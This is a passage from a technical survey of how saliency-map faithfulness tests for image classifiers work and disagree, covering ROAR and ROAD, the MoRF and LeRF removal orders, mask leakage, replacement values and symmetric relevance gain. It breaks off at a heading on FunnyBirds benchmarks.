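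When they removed the half of the pixels that this method ranked highest (MoRF), the new networks still reached 75.0% accuracy, at least as high as when they removed only the top tenth. This suggests that the method missed the important pixels. But accuracy was 81.3% when they removed the lower half (LeRF), which suggests that it found them. Across all eight methods, the rank correlation between the two orders was −0.01 with retraining and 0.01 without. Hooker and colleagues' figures for ROAR and KAR, which use the same two orders with retraining, show a stronger reversal.

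### How the shape of a hole reveals the class

A mask is a black-and-white image showing which pixels the tester removed. Suppose a network classifies whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good saliency map highlights the object, so under MoRF the tester greys out a patch on the left in half of the images and on the right in the other half. The object is gone, but a retrained network can use the grey patch's position to classify every image correctly. Accuracy does not fall, so the good map gets a very poor score.

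Under LeRF, the same effect can give a useless map a high score. Rong and colleagues describe a map whose ranking removes pixels from the top of the image first for one class and from the bottom first for the other. The map contains no information about which pixels matter, but a retrained network can identify the class from where pixels are missing, so the map gets a perfect score.

A mask that reveals the class raises the retrained network's accuracy in both removal orders. High accuracy counts against a map under MoRF and in its favour under LeRF, so a method that produces such masks should drop in the first ranking and rise in the second, as Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad did.

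### Separating the mask from the pixels

Rong and colleagues make the argument precise with mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing tells you about another. It sets limits on accuracy. With two equally common classes, for example, an image that carries 0.5 bits about the class allows a best possible accuracy of between 75% and 89%. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the altered image. Then

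$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side is what the altered image reveals about the class, which largely determines the accuracy after retraining. On the right are three quantities:

- I(C; x′ | M) is what the remaining pixels reveal to someone who already knows the mask. This is what the tester wants to measure.
- I(C; M) is what the mask reveals on its own.
- I(C; M | x′) is what the mask would still add for someone who has seen the altered image. The paper calls it the mitigator, because it cancels some or all of the mask's contribution.

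In the left-or-right example, the mask reveals the class, so I(C; M) is 1 bit and the remaining pixels add 0 bits. If the tester fills the hole with grey, anyone can see the mask in the altered image. The mitigator is then 0, the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, and a network can reach 100% accuracy. If the tester could fill the hole so well that nobody could find it, the mitigator would be 1 bit and the total would be 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. Accuracy would then fall to 50%, which is the correct score for a good map.

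Rong and colleagues tested how much real masks reveal by training a ResNet-18 on the masks alone. With masks from Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network trained on full images. They also trained a small network to tell replaced pixels from original ones. It made almost no mistakes when the replacement value was the mean colour, so the mitigator must be close to zero in that case.

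The experiment shows that retrained networks could infer the class from the mask alone, but not how much they relied on it when pixels were also available. A good saliency map can also produce masks that reveal the class. For example, a map that traces the outline of a horse will produce horse-shaped masks. This is a flaw in the test, which penalises the map for such masks under MoRF and rewards it for them under LeRF.

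### Noisy Linear Imputation

The remedy is to make the holes harder to see. Noisy Linear Imputation replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

The weights add up to 1, and direct neighbours count twice as much as diagonal ones. If the direct neighbours have brightness values of 90, 90, 60 and 60, and the diagonal ones 90, 60, 60 and 30, the missing pixel gets 300/6 + 240/12 = 70. The method relies on nearby pixels being similar. On CIFAR-10, the correlation is 0.89 between direct neighbours and 0.82 between diagonal ones.

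When two missing pixels are adjacent, each appears in the other's equation, so the tester writes one equation for every missing pixel and solves them all together. This is fast even for large holes, because each equation involves at most nine pixels. The tester then adds a little random noise, since a network could otherwise learn to recognise pixels that are exact averages of their neighbours.

The small detector network was much worse at spotting these pixels than pixels filled with the mean colour. They are still visible, though, because a large hole becomes a smooth blur, which is more obvious when more of the image is missing.

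### What the new filling changed

With Noisy Linear Imputation and retraining, the four variants of Integrated Gradients ranked in the same order under MoRF and LeRF, with the SmoothGrad variant first in both. When the half of the pixels that this variant ranked highest was removed, the retrained networks reached 67.5% accuracy instead of 75.0%. This drop fits the leakage argument, because the imputation makes it harder for the network to use the locations of the removed pixels. Across all eight methods, the correlation between the MoRF and LeRF rankings rose from −0.01 to 0.61 with retraining, and from 0.01 to 0.58 without it.

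Noisy Linear Imputation also made retraining matter much less. The correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 with the mean colour to 0.84 under MoRF, and from 0.09 to 0.94 under LeRF. Rong and colleagues concluded that testers could skip retraining, so ROAD uses Noisy Linear Imputation with the original network. ROAD is a replacement for ROAR, not a way of predicting ROAR's results with less computation. The correlation between the two is 0.66 on CIFAR-10.

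Removing pixels in both orders can also expose a map that ranks them backwards. With Guided Backpropagation plus SmoothGrad, the network's accuracy was 64.8% after ROAD removed the top half of the pixels and 59.7% after it removed the bottom half, so the pixels ranked lower mattered more. With Integrated Gradients plus SmoothGrad, the figures were 45.6% and 81.0%, so removing the top half did much more damage, as it should.

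### The saving in time

Rong and colleagues timed the evaluation of Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10 with a single graphics card.

| Test | Time |
|---|---|
| Mean colour, retraining (ROAR) | 3,903 s |
| Noisy Linear Imputation, retraining | 4,686 s |
| Mean colour, no retraining | 18.0 s |
| Noisy Linear Imputation, no retraining (ROAD) | 33.3 s |

ROAD takes about half a minute, while ROAR takes more than an hour. The paper gives the ratio as 0.9% in a table and 0.7% in the text. The first figure is 33.3 seconds divided by 3,903 seconds. The second matches 33.3 divided by 4,686, so it seems to compare ROAD with retraining on the same filling instead of with ROAR as Hooker and colleagues defined it. Either way, ROAD takes about 99% less time, and nearly all of that reduction comes from dropping the retraining. The new filling adds 15 seconds.

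### Whether leakage explains the disagreement

Rong and colleagues write that leakage might be responsible for "a major share of the inconsistency". The improvement on CIFAR-10 supports this explanation, but several of their other results do not fit it.

One problem is that the two orders disagreed just as much without retraining. The original network never saw masked images in training, so it could not have learned which holes go with which class. The disagreement is more likely to arise because images with grey pixels are out-of-distribution, though a hole might also happen to look like an object. Noisy Linear Imputation makes images less unusual and masks harder to read, so we can't tell from the better agreement which change was responsible.

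In the appendix, the researchers also filled holes with a GAN, a generative network trained to produce realistic content, and repeated the experiments on Food-101. The table gives the rank correlation between MoRF and LeRF.

| Dataset and test | Mean colour | Noisy Linear Imputation | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10, no retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 | −0.07 |
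| Food-101, retraining | −0.26 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Food-101, no retraining | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.44 |

The GAN hid the masks best, so it should have produced the best agreement if leakage were the main cause of disagreement. But on CIFAR-10 it did worse than Noisy Linear Imputation, and without retraining it did no better than the mean colour. The comparison is confounded, though, because the GAN sometimes invents features, such as new patterns on a dog's coat, and produces artefacts when most of the image is missing.

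The results on Food-101 are the more serious problem for ROAD. Without retraining, the correlation between the two removal orders fell from 0.32 with the mean colour to −0.03 with Noisy Linear Imputation. Rong and colleagues explain that the methods' curves are often very close together on this dataset, so small differences can change the ranking. That may be right, but the evidence that ROAD is consistent between orders still comes from only one dataset of very small images. The evidence for skipping retraining is stronger, since results with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.81 in both orders on Food-101.

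### Redundancy alone can reverse a verdict

The two orders can disagree even without leakage. Suppose an image has three patches, A, B and D. The network's score is 0.6 if at least one of A and B is present, plus 0.4 if D is present. A and B contain the same evidence, so swapping them in a ranking changes nothing, which leaves three different rankings to compare.

| Ranking | Scores under MoRF | Average (low is good) | Scores under LeRF | Average (high is good) |
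|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, A, B | 0.6, 0.6, 0 | 0.40 | 1.0, 0.4, 0 | 0.47 |
| A, B, D | 1.0, 0.4, 0 | 0.47 | 0.6, 0.6, 0 | 0.40 |
| A, D, B | 1.0, 0.6, 0 | 0.53 | 1.0, 0.6, 0 | 0.53 |

The ranking A, D, B is the worst of the three under MoRF and the best under LeRF. MoRF removes A first, which has no effect while B remains. LeRF removes B first, which has no effect while A remains, leaving A and D, the smallest set that gives the full score. The rank correlation between the two orders is −0.5, even though the example involves no retraining, replacement value or mask that a network could use.

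This reversal could not happen if the score were a simple sum of contributions from the patches. MoRF would remove the top patches and subtract their contributions from the total, while LeRF would keep the same patches and add their contributions up. Any ranking that lowered the MoRF average would raise the LeRF average by the same amount, so the two orders would always agree. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, cite a related result by Hama and colleagues showing that both orders have the same best ranking when the model is additive. A reversal on an unmodified network is therefore a sign that patches interact, either because several patches carry the same evidence or because of how the network responds to the altered image.

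Deletion and insertion can disagree for the same reason, as the photograph of two goldfish showed. Repeated evidence is common in real photographs. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski et al., 2026) shows 14 ImageNet photographs that contain several objects of the same class, such as a basket of strawberries or a row of monitors. The paper's method, SEAMS, searches for a small set of pixels that preserves the network's output and marks one or a few of the objects. Another method, DAVE, marks all of them. Both maps can be correct, because one strawberry may be enough for the prediction even though every strawberry contributes to it.

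Rong and colleagues similarly concede that the two orders may measure different qualities, since a method might be particularly good at finding irrelevant pixels, and that perfect agreement "might not even be desirable". This weakens the case for treating a higher correlation between the orders as proof of a better test. If a network has redundant evidence, a test that makes the orders agree may hide a real difference between them.

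### Edges, negative values and scattered pixels

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, had already found a reversal on CIFAR-10 without retraining. They compared four saliency methods and an edge filter, changing up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels. When they replaced pixels with the mean colour, the gradient multiplied by the input was the best method under MoRF and the worst under LeRF. The edge filter, which served as a control, and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP, ranked highest under LeRF.

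Tomsett and colleagues suggest two causes. Edge-like maps give low values to large areas of plain colour, and painting over these areas removes little information, which helps the maps under LeRF. Under MoRF, the tester paints over the edges, but the grey pixels still form a line, so the edge remains visible with a different contrast. Random colours destroy edges more thoroughly, and both edge-like rankings did better under MoRF when the tester used random colours instead of grey.

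The second cause is negative values. LeRF starts with the most negative pixels, which supposedly count as evidence against the class, so removing them should make the network more confident. But the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, and on those, removing the pixels could do little except lower its confidence. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was 80% or less, the methods with negative values beat the random order under LeRF.

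Some images also seem to be fragile whatever the tester removes. For SHAP, the sizes of the falls under MoRF and LeRF had a correlation of 0.77 across images. A large fall is good under MoRF but bad under LeRF, so SHAP maps that looked good in one order tended to look bad in the other. A score for a single image therefore needs to be compared with the score for random removal on the same image.

Noisy Linear Imputation introduces its own bias because it can rebuild a photograph from scattered pixels. Trędowicz and colleagues kept 10% of the pixels in 100 photographs and filled in the rest with ROAD's method. When the kept pixels were chosen at random, a vision transformer (ViT-S/16) gave the correct class an average probability of 51.6%. The average was 28.3% with the top 10% according to Integrated Gradients, and 13.5% with a box in the centre of the photograph. Random pixels did better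 than the Integrated Gradients map because they were spread evenly enough for the averaging to recover much of the picture.

Under LeRF, ROAD can therefore reward maps whose top pixels are scattered. Under MoRF it favors maps whose top pixels are clustered, because the filling easily repairs scattered holes but not solid ones. This may be why blurring the maps improved most of Song and colleagues' ROAD scores. The geometry of a map can make the two orders give different results even if the mask leaks no information to the network.

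### Room to fall and room to rise

The two orders also disagree because they are rarely equally sensitive. Suppose a network's probability averages 0.8 as a tester removes segments at random. A perfect map could lower the MoRF average by at most 0.8 but raise the LeRF average by at most 0.2. If the random average were 0.2 instead, LeRF would have more room to separate good maps from bad ones.

Blücher and colleagues tested 40 combinations of segment count, replacement value and network on 100 ImageNet photographs. As the network's average confidence under random removal rose, the gaps between saliency methods grew under MoRF (correlation 0.88) and shrank under LeRF (−0.92). A replacement value that leaves the network fairly confident therefore suits MoRF, and one that sharply lowers its confidence suits LeRF.

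The 40 combinations produced 17 different rankings of the methods under MoRF and 23 under LeRF. In one comparison with LRP and the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients ranked first under MoRF and last under LeRF when the researchers filled the holes with parts of other photographs. When they used a diffusion model, which generates realistic content, Integrated Gradients ranked last under MoRF and first under LeRF. The researchers point out that anyone who wanted to promote a method could look for the set-up in which it wins.

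Their solution is the symmetric relevance gain (SRG), the area under the LeRF curve minus the area under the MoRF curve. A random ranking scores zero on average, whatever the replacement value. With SRG, the 40 combinations produced only seven different rankings of the methods, which differed only in the order of neighbouring methods near the bottom.

SRG is a sensible summary, and its added stability is useful, but a single number doesn't show which removal order a map scored well on. In the three-patch example, the ranking A, D, B gets an SRG of 0.53 − 0.53 = 0, the same as a random ranking. Yet it is the only ranking that starts with the stronger evidence and has a sufficient pair of patches, without the duplicate, in its first two places. The LeRF score alone would be more useful to someone who wants to know which parts of a photograph are enough for the prediction.

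### Both orders in the papers of 2026

Papers still differ in whether they use one removal order or both. *H-Sets* (2026), which looks for groups of pixels that a classifier uses jointly, reports ROAD only under MoRF. Its stated reason is that both orders gave the same results in the original paper. This overstates the finding, since the correlation between ROAD's two orders was 0.58 on CIFAR-10 and −0.03 on Food-101. Schinagl and colleagues run two separate tests, one removing the regions with the highest values and the other removing those with the lowest, and track the classifier's accuracy in each.

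Trędowicz and colleagues give full ROAD results in both orders. The table shows the areas under the curves for the ViT-B/16 transformer, as percentages.

| Method | MoRF (low is good) | Rank | LeRF (high is good) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-LRP | 23.2 | 1= | 71.6 | 7 |
| LeGrad | 23.2 | 1= | 71.3 | 8 |
| iGOS++ | 27.4 | 3 | 76.2 | 6 |
| SEAMS | 39.7 | 4 | 80.2 | 2 |
| Extremal Perturbations | 44.4 | 5 | 70.4 | 9 |
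| Integrated Gradients | 51.2 | 6 | 83.1 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 52.7 | 7 | 65.8 | 10 |
| Input × gradient | 55.1 | 8 | 79.6 | 3 |
| DAVE | 64.7 | 9 | 76.7 | 4 |
| A-LRP | 66.4 | 10 | 76.6 | 5 |

The rank correlation between the two orders is about −0.3, and −0.2 on a second transformer, DeiT-III-B/16, so ROAD's filling does not guarantee that they agree. The scores span 43 points under MoRF but only 17 under LeRF, as expected with a gentle replacement value, which leaves little room for scores to differ under LeRF.

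Negative values help explain why Integrated Gradients leads under LeRF. Trędowicz and colleagues observe that replacing the pixels this method scores most negative removes evidence against the class, which raises the probability above its value for the intact photo. In Tomsett and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, negative values had the opposite effect because the network's confidence was already too high to rise much further.

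The ranking also depends on the share of pixels removed. When only the top 10% of pixels remain, SEAMS leads with an average probability of 74.2%, against 51.0% for Integrated Gradients. The paper's main text presents this setting, while the full curves, on which SEAMS comes second and fourth, are in the appendix. This setting suits a method designed to find small sufficient regions, but someone who read only the main text would get a more favourable picture of SEAMS than the full curves give.

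Kakati and Puhan (2026) use the LeRF area minus the MoRF area as their main score for *MambaLIFT*, a method for explaining VMamba, a type of network that reads a photograph as several long sequences. They rank pixels by absolute attribution, so LeRF starts with the pixels whose attributions are closest to zero, not the most negative ones. They chose their settings on 1,000 photographs and tested on another 1,000, with the mean colour fixed in advance as the main replacement value. MambaLIFT beat the most closely related method, MambaLRP, on both networks. When they replaced pixels with a blurred copy instead, MambaLIFT was only no worse than MambaLRP on the smaller network and equivalent to it on the larger one. The comparison therefore still depended on the replacement value, even though the score combined both removal orders.

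## What replaces a deleted pixel

MambaLIFT's lead over its closest rival depended on whether the tester replaced deleted pixels with the mean colour or with a blurred copy of the image. A model with only two input pixels, A and B, shows why this can happen. Its score is 3A + B, and pixel values run from −1 (black) through 0 (mid-grey) to 1 (white). If A is 0.1 and B is 1, the score is 1.3.

If a tester blackens A, the score drops by 3 × (0.1 + 1) = 3.3. Blackening B lowers it by 1 × (1 + 1) = 2, so A matters more. With mid-grey in place of black, the drops are 0.3 for A and 1.0 for B, so B matters more. In general, replacing a pixel of value x_i and weight w_i with the value r lowers the score by

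$$\Delta_i = w_i\,(x_i - r)$$

The two pixels swap ranks at r = −0.35, a dark grey. Painting over A with white raises the score by 2.7, while painting over B with white doesn't change it.

A pixel's importance is undefined until the tester decides what to compare the pixel with, and no single value represents missing data for every model. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a medical model that uses a patient's blood sugar. Setting the level to 0 does not represent a missing reading, because a blood sugar level of 0 would be fatal.

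The replacement value also determines which saliency method scores better. The plain gradient gives A and B the values 3 and 1, so it ranks A first and gets the better deletion score with black. The gradient multiplied by the input gives them 0.3 and 1.0, so it ranks B first and scores better with mid-grey.

### Two propositions about linear models

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024; posted December 2025) extends this argument to linear models of any size. The best ranking for deletion orders pixels by how much removing each one lowers the model's output, with the largest drop first. If the replacement value is 0, the drop is the pixel's weight times its value. Gradient times input, occlusion, and Integrated Gradients with an all-zero reference image all compute this product, and RISE ranks the pixels in the same order, so all four methods get the best possible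 deletion score. The proof in the appendix assigns step counts to the pixels in reverse order, but its conclusion is right.

In the other proposition, the tester adds noise, a random number between 0 and 1, to each selected pixel. The paper concludes that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which rank pixels by weight alone, are now optimal. This is wrong because the noise is positive. It averages +0.5, so adding it to a pixel of weight 3 raises the expected score by 1.5, while adding it to a pixel of weight 1 raises it by only 0.5. A low deletion score requires starting with the smallest weight, so the gradient's order is the worst possible. The proposition would hold if the noise lowered the pixel values.

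It also doesn't describe the paper's own experiments, where noise replaces the deleted pixels instead of being added to them. For a linear model, this has the same effect on average as r = 0.5, where neither weight alone nor weight times value gives the best order in general. The error doesn't affect the broader claim that the best method depends on the replacement value even for linear models, because the two-pixel example proves it without noise.

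### Eleven replacement values

For the main experiment, Picard and colleagues computed deletion scores for more than 15 saliency methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 11 ways of replacing deleted pixels. Five use a plain colour: zero, the mean or median of the dataset, the mean of the photograph itself, or a random colour. Two use different kinds of random noise. Two shuffle the deleted pixels, either across the whole image or within a small area. The last two use the image's Fourier transform, which describes it as a sum of waves, and scramble either the waves' strengths or their positions.

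The deletion ranking changed greatly with the replacement value, while the insertion ranking was much steadier. Picard and colleagues argue that this steadiness is not a good reason to prefer insertion. They measured how unusual each altered image was by its distance from the nearest training image, using the network's internal features instead of the raw pixels. They report that about 80% of insertion's score comes from out-of-distribution images, while most of deletion's score comes from images that still resemble the original photograph.

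On their account, insertion mainly gives high scores to maps that quickly turn an unfamiliar image into a familiar one. Much the same maps do this whatever the tester starts from, so the test can give steady results while measuring the wrong thing. The 80% figure is less precise than it sounds. In the chart's caption, it is the portion of the score that they marked on each curve, so the finding is that the images within this portion were mostly unusual for insertion and mostly ordinary for deletion.

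The stability did not fully carry over to a vision transformer either. In a test with nine replacement values and 6,000 saliency maps, deletion was as unstable as before and insertion was slightly unstable. Picard and colleagues suspect that the network's architecture and training are responsible.

### Removing information without making a strange image

Picard and colleagues want a replacement value to remove the information in the deleted region while keeping the image similar to the training data. They measured removal by how far the network's class scores fell. Among existing replacement values, those that removed the most information also pushed images furthest from the training data, and none did well on both requirements.

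The ResNet-50 was also tested on images made only of replacement material. For most of the replacement values, it confidently named a class, although an empty image should give every class nearly the same score. This can distort deletion tests that record probabilities. If the network classifies the replacement material as a curtain, some of the fall in the "goldfish" probability comes from the rise in "curtain", but the tester will attribute it to the pixels that the map selected.

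Blücher and colleagues judge replacement values differently. They remove segments at random and average the network's output for the original class over the whole removal curve. A high average, in their view, means that the network can still use the parts of the photograph that remain, so its outputs are reliable. They compared five fillings:

- the mean colour of the dataset
- parts of other photographs
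- a colour taken from the photograph itself
- inpainting, which extends the surrounding pixels into the gap
- content generated by a diffusion model

The filling had the largest effect on the average, with a typical spread of 0.188, followed by the number of segments (0.074), the network (0.055) and the shape of the segments (0.037). Because shape mattered least, an algorithm that uses a lot of compute to outline whole objects is generally not worth using here. Plain colours worked better with a few large segments, while inpainting and diffusion worked better with many small ones, whose contents are easier to guess.

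Some of the results would be hard to predict by looking at the altered images. Parts of other photographs consist of natural pixels, yet they lowered the network's confidence steeply because they conflict with what remains of the original. Grey patches look unnatural, and they lowered the confidence of a standard ResNet-50. But a ResNet-50 trained on heavily altered images stayed confident even when grey covered much of the photograph, apparently because it had learned to ignore plain patches. The effect of a replacement value can therefore depend on how the network was trained.

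The two research groups want partly opposite things from a filling. Picard and colleagues favour one that makes the class scores fall, which shows that the information has gone. Blücher and colleagues prefer the network to stay confident, as a sign that the filling has not disturbed it. However, confidence can also stay high because the filling restored the removed evidence.

### Generative filling and the snow around the husky

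Filling deleted pixels with the diffusion model kept both ResNets more confident than any other filling did. When Blücher and colleagues tested a vision transformer, its confidence fell at about the same rate whether the deleted patches were filled by diffusion or left out, and its internal features were similar. This is good evidence that a generated filling adds little disturbance of its own.

Picard and colleagues object that such a filling may not remove anything. Suppose a network recognises huskies only by the snow around them. A faithful map ranks the snow highest, so the tester deletes some of it. The generative model uses the remaining snow as context and fills the gap with more snow. The network's output hardly changes, and the faithful map gets a bad score. A map that wrongly highlights the dog does no worse. The generative model replaces the dog with snow as well, which gives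 the network more of the evidence it relies on.

The paper's appendix shows a related problem, in which one saliency map selects scattered pixels and another selects compact areas, but the generative model rebuilds the same scene after either set is deleted. The two maps would therefore get similar deletion scores. The result then depends on how well the generative model fills in deleted pixels, which has nothing to do with the network under study. ROAD's Noisy Linear Imputation should have a milder form of this weakness, since it can rebuild a plain area such as snow from the pixels at its edge.

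The disagreement comes from two meanings of "missing", which Blücher and colleagues distinguish in their description of fillings. A conditional filling is plausible given the rest of the photograph. It measures what a region adds to the information visible elsewhere, which is almost nothing for snow surrounded by snow. A marginal filling ignores the rest of the photograph and breaks the connection between the region and its surroundings. It comes closer to testing whether the network uses the region, but it produces images that make no sense. A marginal filling is more useful to someone who suspects that a network relies on the background, because a conditional filling from a diffusion model could hide that reliance.

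### An empty image for each network

Picard and colleagues conclude that the replacement should depend on the network, not on the photograph. A grey patch looks empty to people, but a network may have learned to treat grey as evidence for some class. They therefore search for an image that is empty for the particular network, meaning that it produces zeros in the penultimate layer. The last layer then outputs only its fixed bias terms.

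Many images that satisfy such a condition would look like noise, so they restrict the search with a technique called MaCo. It fixes the strength of every wave in the image at the average for the dataset and adjusts only the positions of the waves. If ρ stands for the fixed strengths, φ for the positions, F⁻¹ for the inverse Fourier transform, which turns waves back into pixels, and h for the network up to its penultimate layer, the search looks for

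$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi}\ \left\| h\!\left(F^{-1}(\rho\, e^{i\varphi})\right) \right\|^2$$

The tester runs this search once per network and then replaces the deleted pixels with pixels from the resulting image. The images for nine ImageNet networks looked very different from one another. On the ResNet-50, the new replacement removed more information than existing ones while keeping the altered images closer to the training data.

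This improves the trade-off, but Picard and colleagues do not show that it ranks saliency methods more accurately. Showing that would require maps whose quality is already known. They also acknowledge that the search may not find the best image. Moreover, the condition applies to the complete image. When the tester copies a few patches of it into a photograph of a bird, the patches have borders and neighbours that were not part of the search, and the network may no longer treat them as empty.

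### Combining both removal orders

Blücher and colleagues' own remedy, SRG (the LeRF area minus the MoRF area), keeps the replacement value and changes the score. If R is the area for random removal, which depends heavily on the filling, then

$$\text{SRG} = (\text{LeRF} - R) + (R - \text{MoRF})$$

and R cancels out, so the highest possible total is 1 whatever the filling. This makes the scores much steadier. Across the 40 set-ups, the variance of LRP's score was 0.0110 under MoRF and 0.0128 under LeRF, but only 0.0005 with SRG. A tester can then use cheap inpainting instead of running a diffusion model for every altered image.

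However, when Picard and colleagues computed SRG for 12 saliency methods and 10 replacement values on their ResNet-50, the ranking still changed with the replacement value. In their appendix they call SRG as unstable as deletion and insertion, but in the main text they say only that it does not entirely solve the problem. They think their result differs from the earlier one because Blücher and colleagues included no filling that removes information thoroughly. The number of methods may also have contributed, since 12 methods form 66 pairs that can swap places, while the six attribution methods in the earlier comparison form only 15.

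The two-pixel model shows that no score of this kind can be fully independent of the replacement value. With black, the ranking that puts A first averages −3.0 under MoRF and −2.35 under LeRF, so its SRG is 0.65. With mid-grey, it averages 0.5 under MoRF and 0.15 under LeRF, so its SRG is −0.35. The opposite ranking has an SRG of −0.65 with black and 0.35 with mid-grey, so the winner changes with the replacement value, as in an ordinary deletion test. SRG cancels the replacement value's effect on the network's overall confidence but not its effect on individual pixels, because changing r changes which pixel has the larger influence.

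### A case from breast MRI

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested how much these choices matter in breast MRI. They used 1,022 scans of single breasts from the public ODELIA challenge, labelled as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. Their network, a transformer that reads each scan as a series of slices, classified 57% of the 116 test scans correctly.

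They compared four ways of deleting patches. Two replaced the patches with black or white, using values far outside the scans' brightness range. The third used the lowest brightness found in each scan, and the fourth left the patches out of the transformer's computation. The table gives the deletion scores, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout, Grad-SAM and GMAR all combine gradients with the transformer's attention weights, which determine how much each patch draws on the others. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

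| Method | Black | White | Lowest brightness | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| GMAR (both versions) | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

The replacement value strongly affected how well the test separated the methods from a random order. With black, the best method beat the random order by only 0.009, and the confidence intervals overlapped. With patches left out, the best two beat it by 0.176. Black patches probably disrupted the network so much that their location hardly mattered. Someone who tested only with black might have concluded that none of the methods worked.

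Poolpol and colleagues also write that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement, but their table gives little support for this. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM take the first two places in every column, and HiResCAM is always last. The top two do change places, but the differences of 0.001 to 0.010 are well within the confidence intervals. There is some doubt about the lower ranks, because another table in the paper lists the two versions of GMAR at 0.445 and 0.447 with patches left out, instead of 0.412. Those scores would put them below HiResCAM.

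Averaging each method's maps over the three classes had a larger effect on the ranking. Poolpol and colleagues also tested these averaged maps for a fairer comparison, because Grad-CAM normally explains one class at a time, while some attention maps are the same for every class. With patches left out, averaging worsened Grad-CAM's deletion score from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from the random order's score, and moved it from joint first place to last among the averaged methods. HiResCAM's score hardly changed, from 0.417 to 0.421.

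They also compared insertion with deletion, and the complete curve with its first 30%. Grad-CAM was slightly better on insertion, at 0.637 against 0.621, while Gradient Attention Rollout was slightly better on the first 30% of the deletion curve. They did not vary the patch size or whether the tester tracks the predicted or the true class, though they note that both can affect the result. The choice of class could matter a good deal here, because the network is wrong on 43% of the scans.

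For transformers, the study supports leaving patches out instead of painting over them, which avoids having to choose a colour. This is not possible with ordinary convolutional networks.

### When the test and the saliency method share a replacement value

Some saliency methods use a replacement value themselves, and a test that uses the same value may favour them. For example, Integrated Gradients with a black reference image always gives black pixels a score of zero, so its map ignores the black parts of a killer whale. If the tester also deletes pixels by painting them black, those parts do not change and the test cannot reveal the omission, whereas painting them grey would reveal it.

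In the two-pixel model, Integrated Gradients with a black reference gives A and B the values 3.3 and 2, which are exactly the drops a tester measures when replacing each pixel with black. With a mid-grey reference, it gives 0.3 and 1.0, which are the drops for mid-grey. On any linear model, the method gets a perfect score if the test replaces pixels using the method's reference image, but it can fail if the test uses a different one.

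*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* found a hint of this in a real network. It compared several reference images for Integrated Gradients on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, replacing the top-ranked pixels with either the mean colour or a blur. The blurred reference did especially well when the test also used blur. The article raises but does not test the possibility that a reference of random noise would gain in the same way from a test that uses noise.

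Blücher and colleagues measured the effect with Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a segment over many combinations of the other segments. The absent segments therefore need a filling. They computed the values with four fillings and ran the test with the same four. The table shows how far each SRG score fell below the score for the matching filling.

| Filling in the saliency method | Test: mean colour | Test: other photographs | Test: colour from the image | Test: inpainting |
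|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 0 | 0.065 | 0.007 | 0.070 |
| Other photographs | 0.001 | 0 | −0.002 | 0.048 |
| Colour from the image | 0.011 | 0.061 | 0 | 0.062 |
| Inpainting | 0.044 | 0.072 | 0.036 | 0 |

Shapley values computed with the same filling as the test scored highest in three of the four tests and were negligibly behind in the other. Swapping one plain colour for another made little difference, but using a plain colour when the test used inpainting lowered the score by 0.06 to 0.07. In the inpainting test, Shapley values scored 0.47 with the matching filling and 0.40 with the worst one, while LRP scored 0.35. Blücher and colleagues find it reassuring that even mismatched Shapley values stayed ahead. This is less reassuring for closer comparisons, because the 0.07 gained by matching the filling is larger than the 0.05 by which the mismatched version beat LRP.

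A replacement colour chosen to avoid matching one method's reference image can match another's. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, compared 15 saliency methods on three datasets and two networks. They replaced deleted pixels with the dataset's mean colour, partly to avoid matching the black reference of standard Integrated Gradients. Their own method, which averages Integrated Gradients over 16 reference images of random noise, came first on both tests. It scored 0.090 on deletion, against 0.264 for standard Integrated Gradients, and 0.458 on insertion, against 0.277.

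The noise in those reference images averages exactly mid-grey, and the mean colour of ImageNet is close to that (−0.03 for red, −0.09 for green and −0.19 for blue on the same scale). For a linear model, averaging over many such references gives the same map as a single mid-grey reference. That map is nearly ideal for a test that replaces deleted pixels with the mean colour, while the map from a black reference is not. The test may therefore have given the new method the kind of advantage that Kavak and Wachinger wanted to deny the old one.

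The match is unlikely to explain the whole lead. Expected Gradients uses training photographs as references, which also average to roughly the mean colour, yet its deletion score was only 0.174. The new method also did best on a measure that deletes no pixels and checks whether the map changes for a different class. Repeating the deletion and insertion tests with black, blurred and inpainted pixels would show how much of the lead depends on the replacement value.

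## Benchmarks with a measurable correct answer

All the tests described so far score a saliency map by how the network responds to damaged photographs, and the score depends on how the photographs are damaged. Some researchers have built benchmarks where they know the important regions in advance or can measure each region's effect directly. They do this by rendering artificial images, training the network to cope with missing patches, or tiling several photographs into one.

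### FunnyBirds

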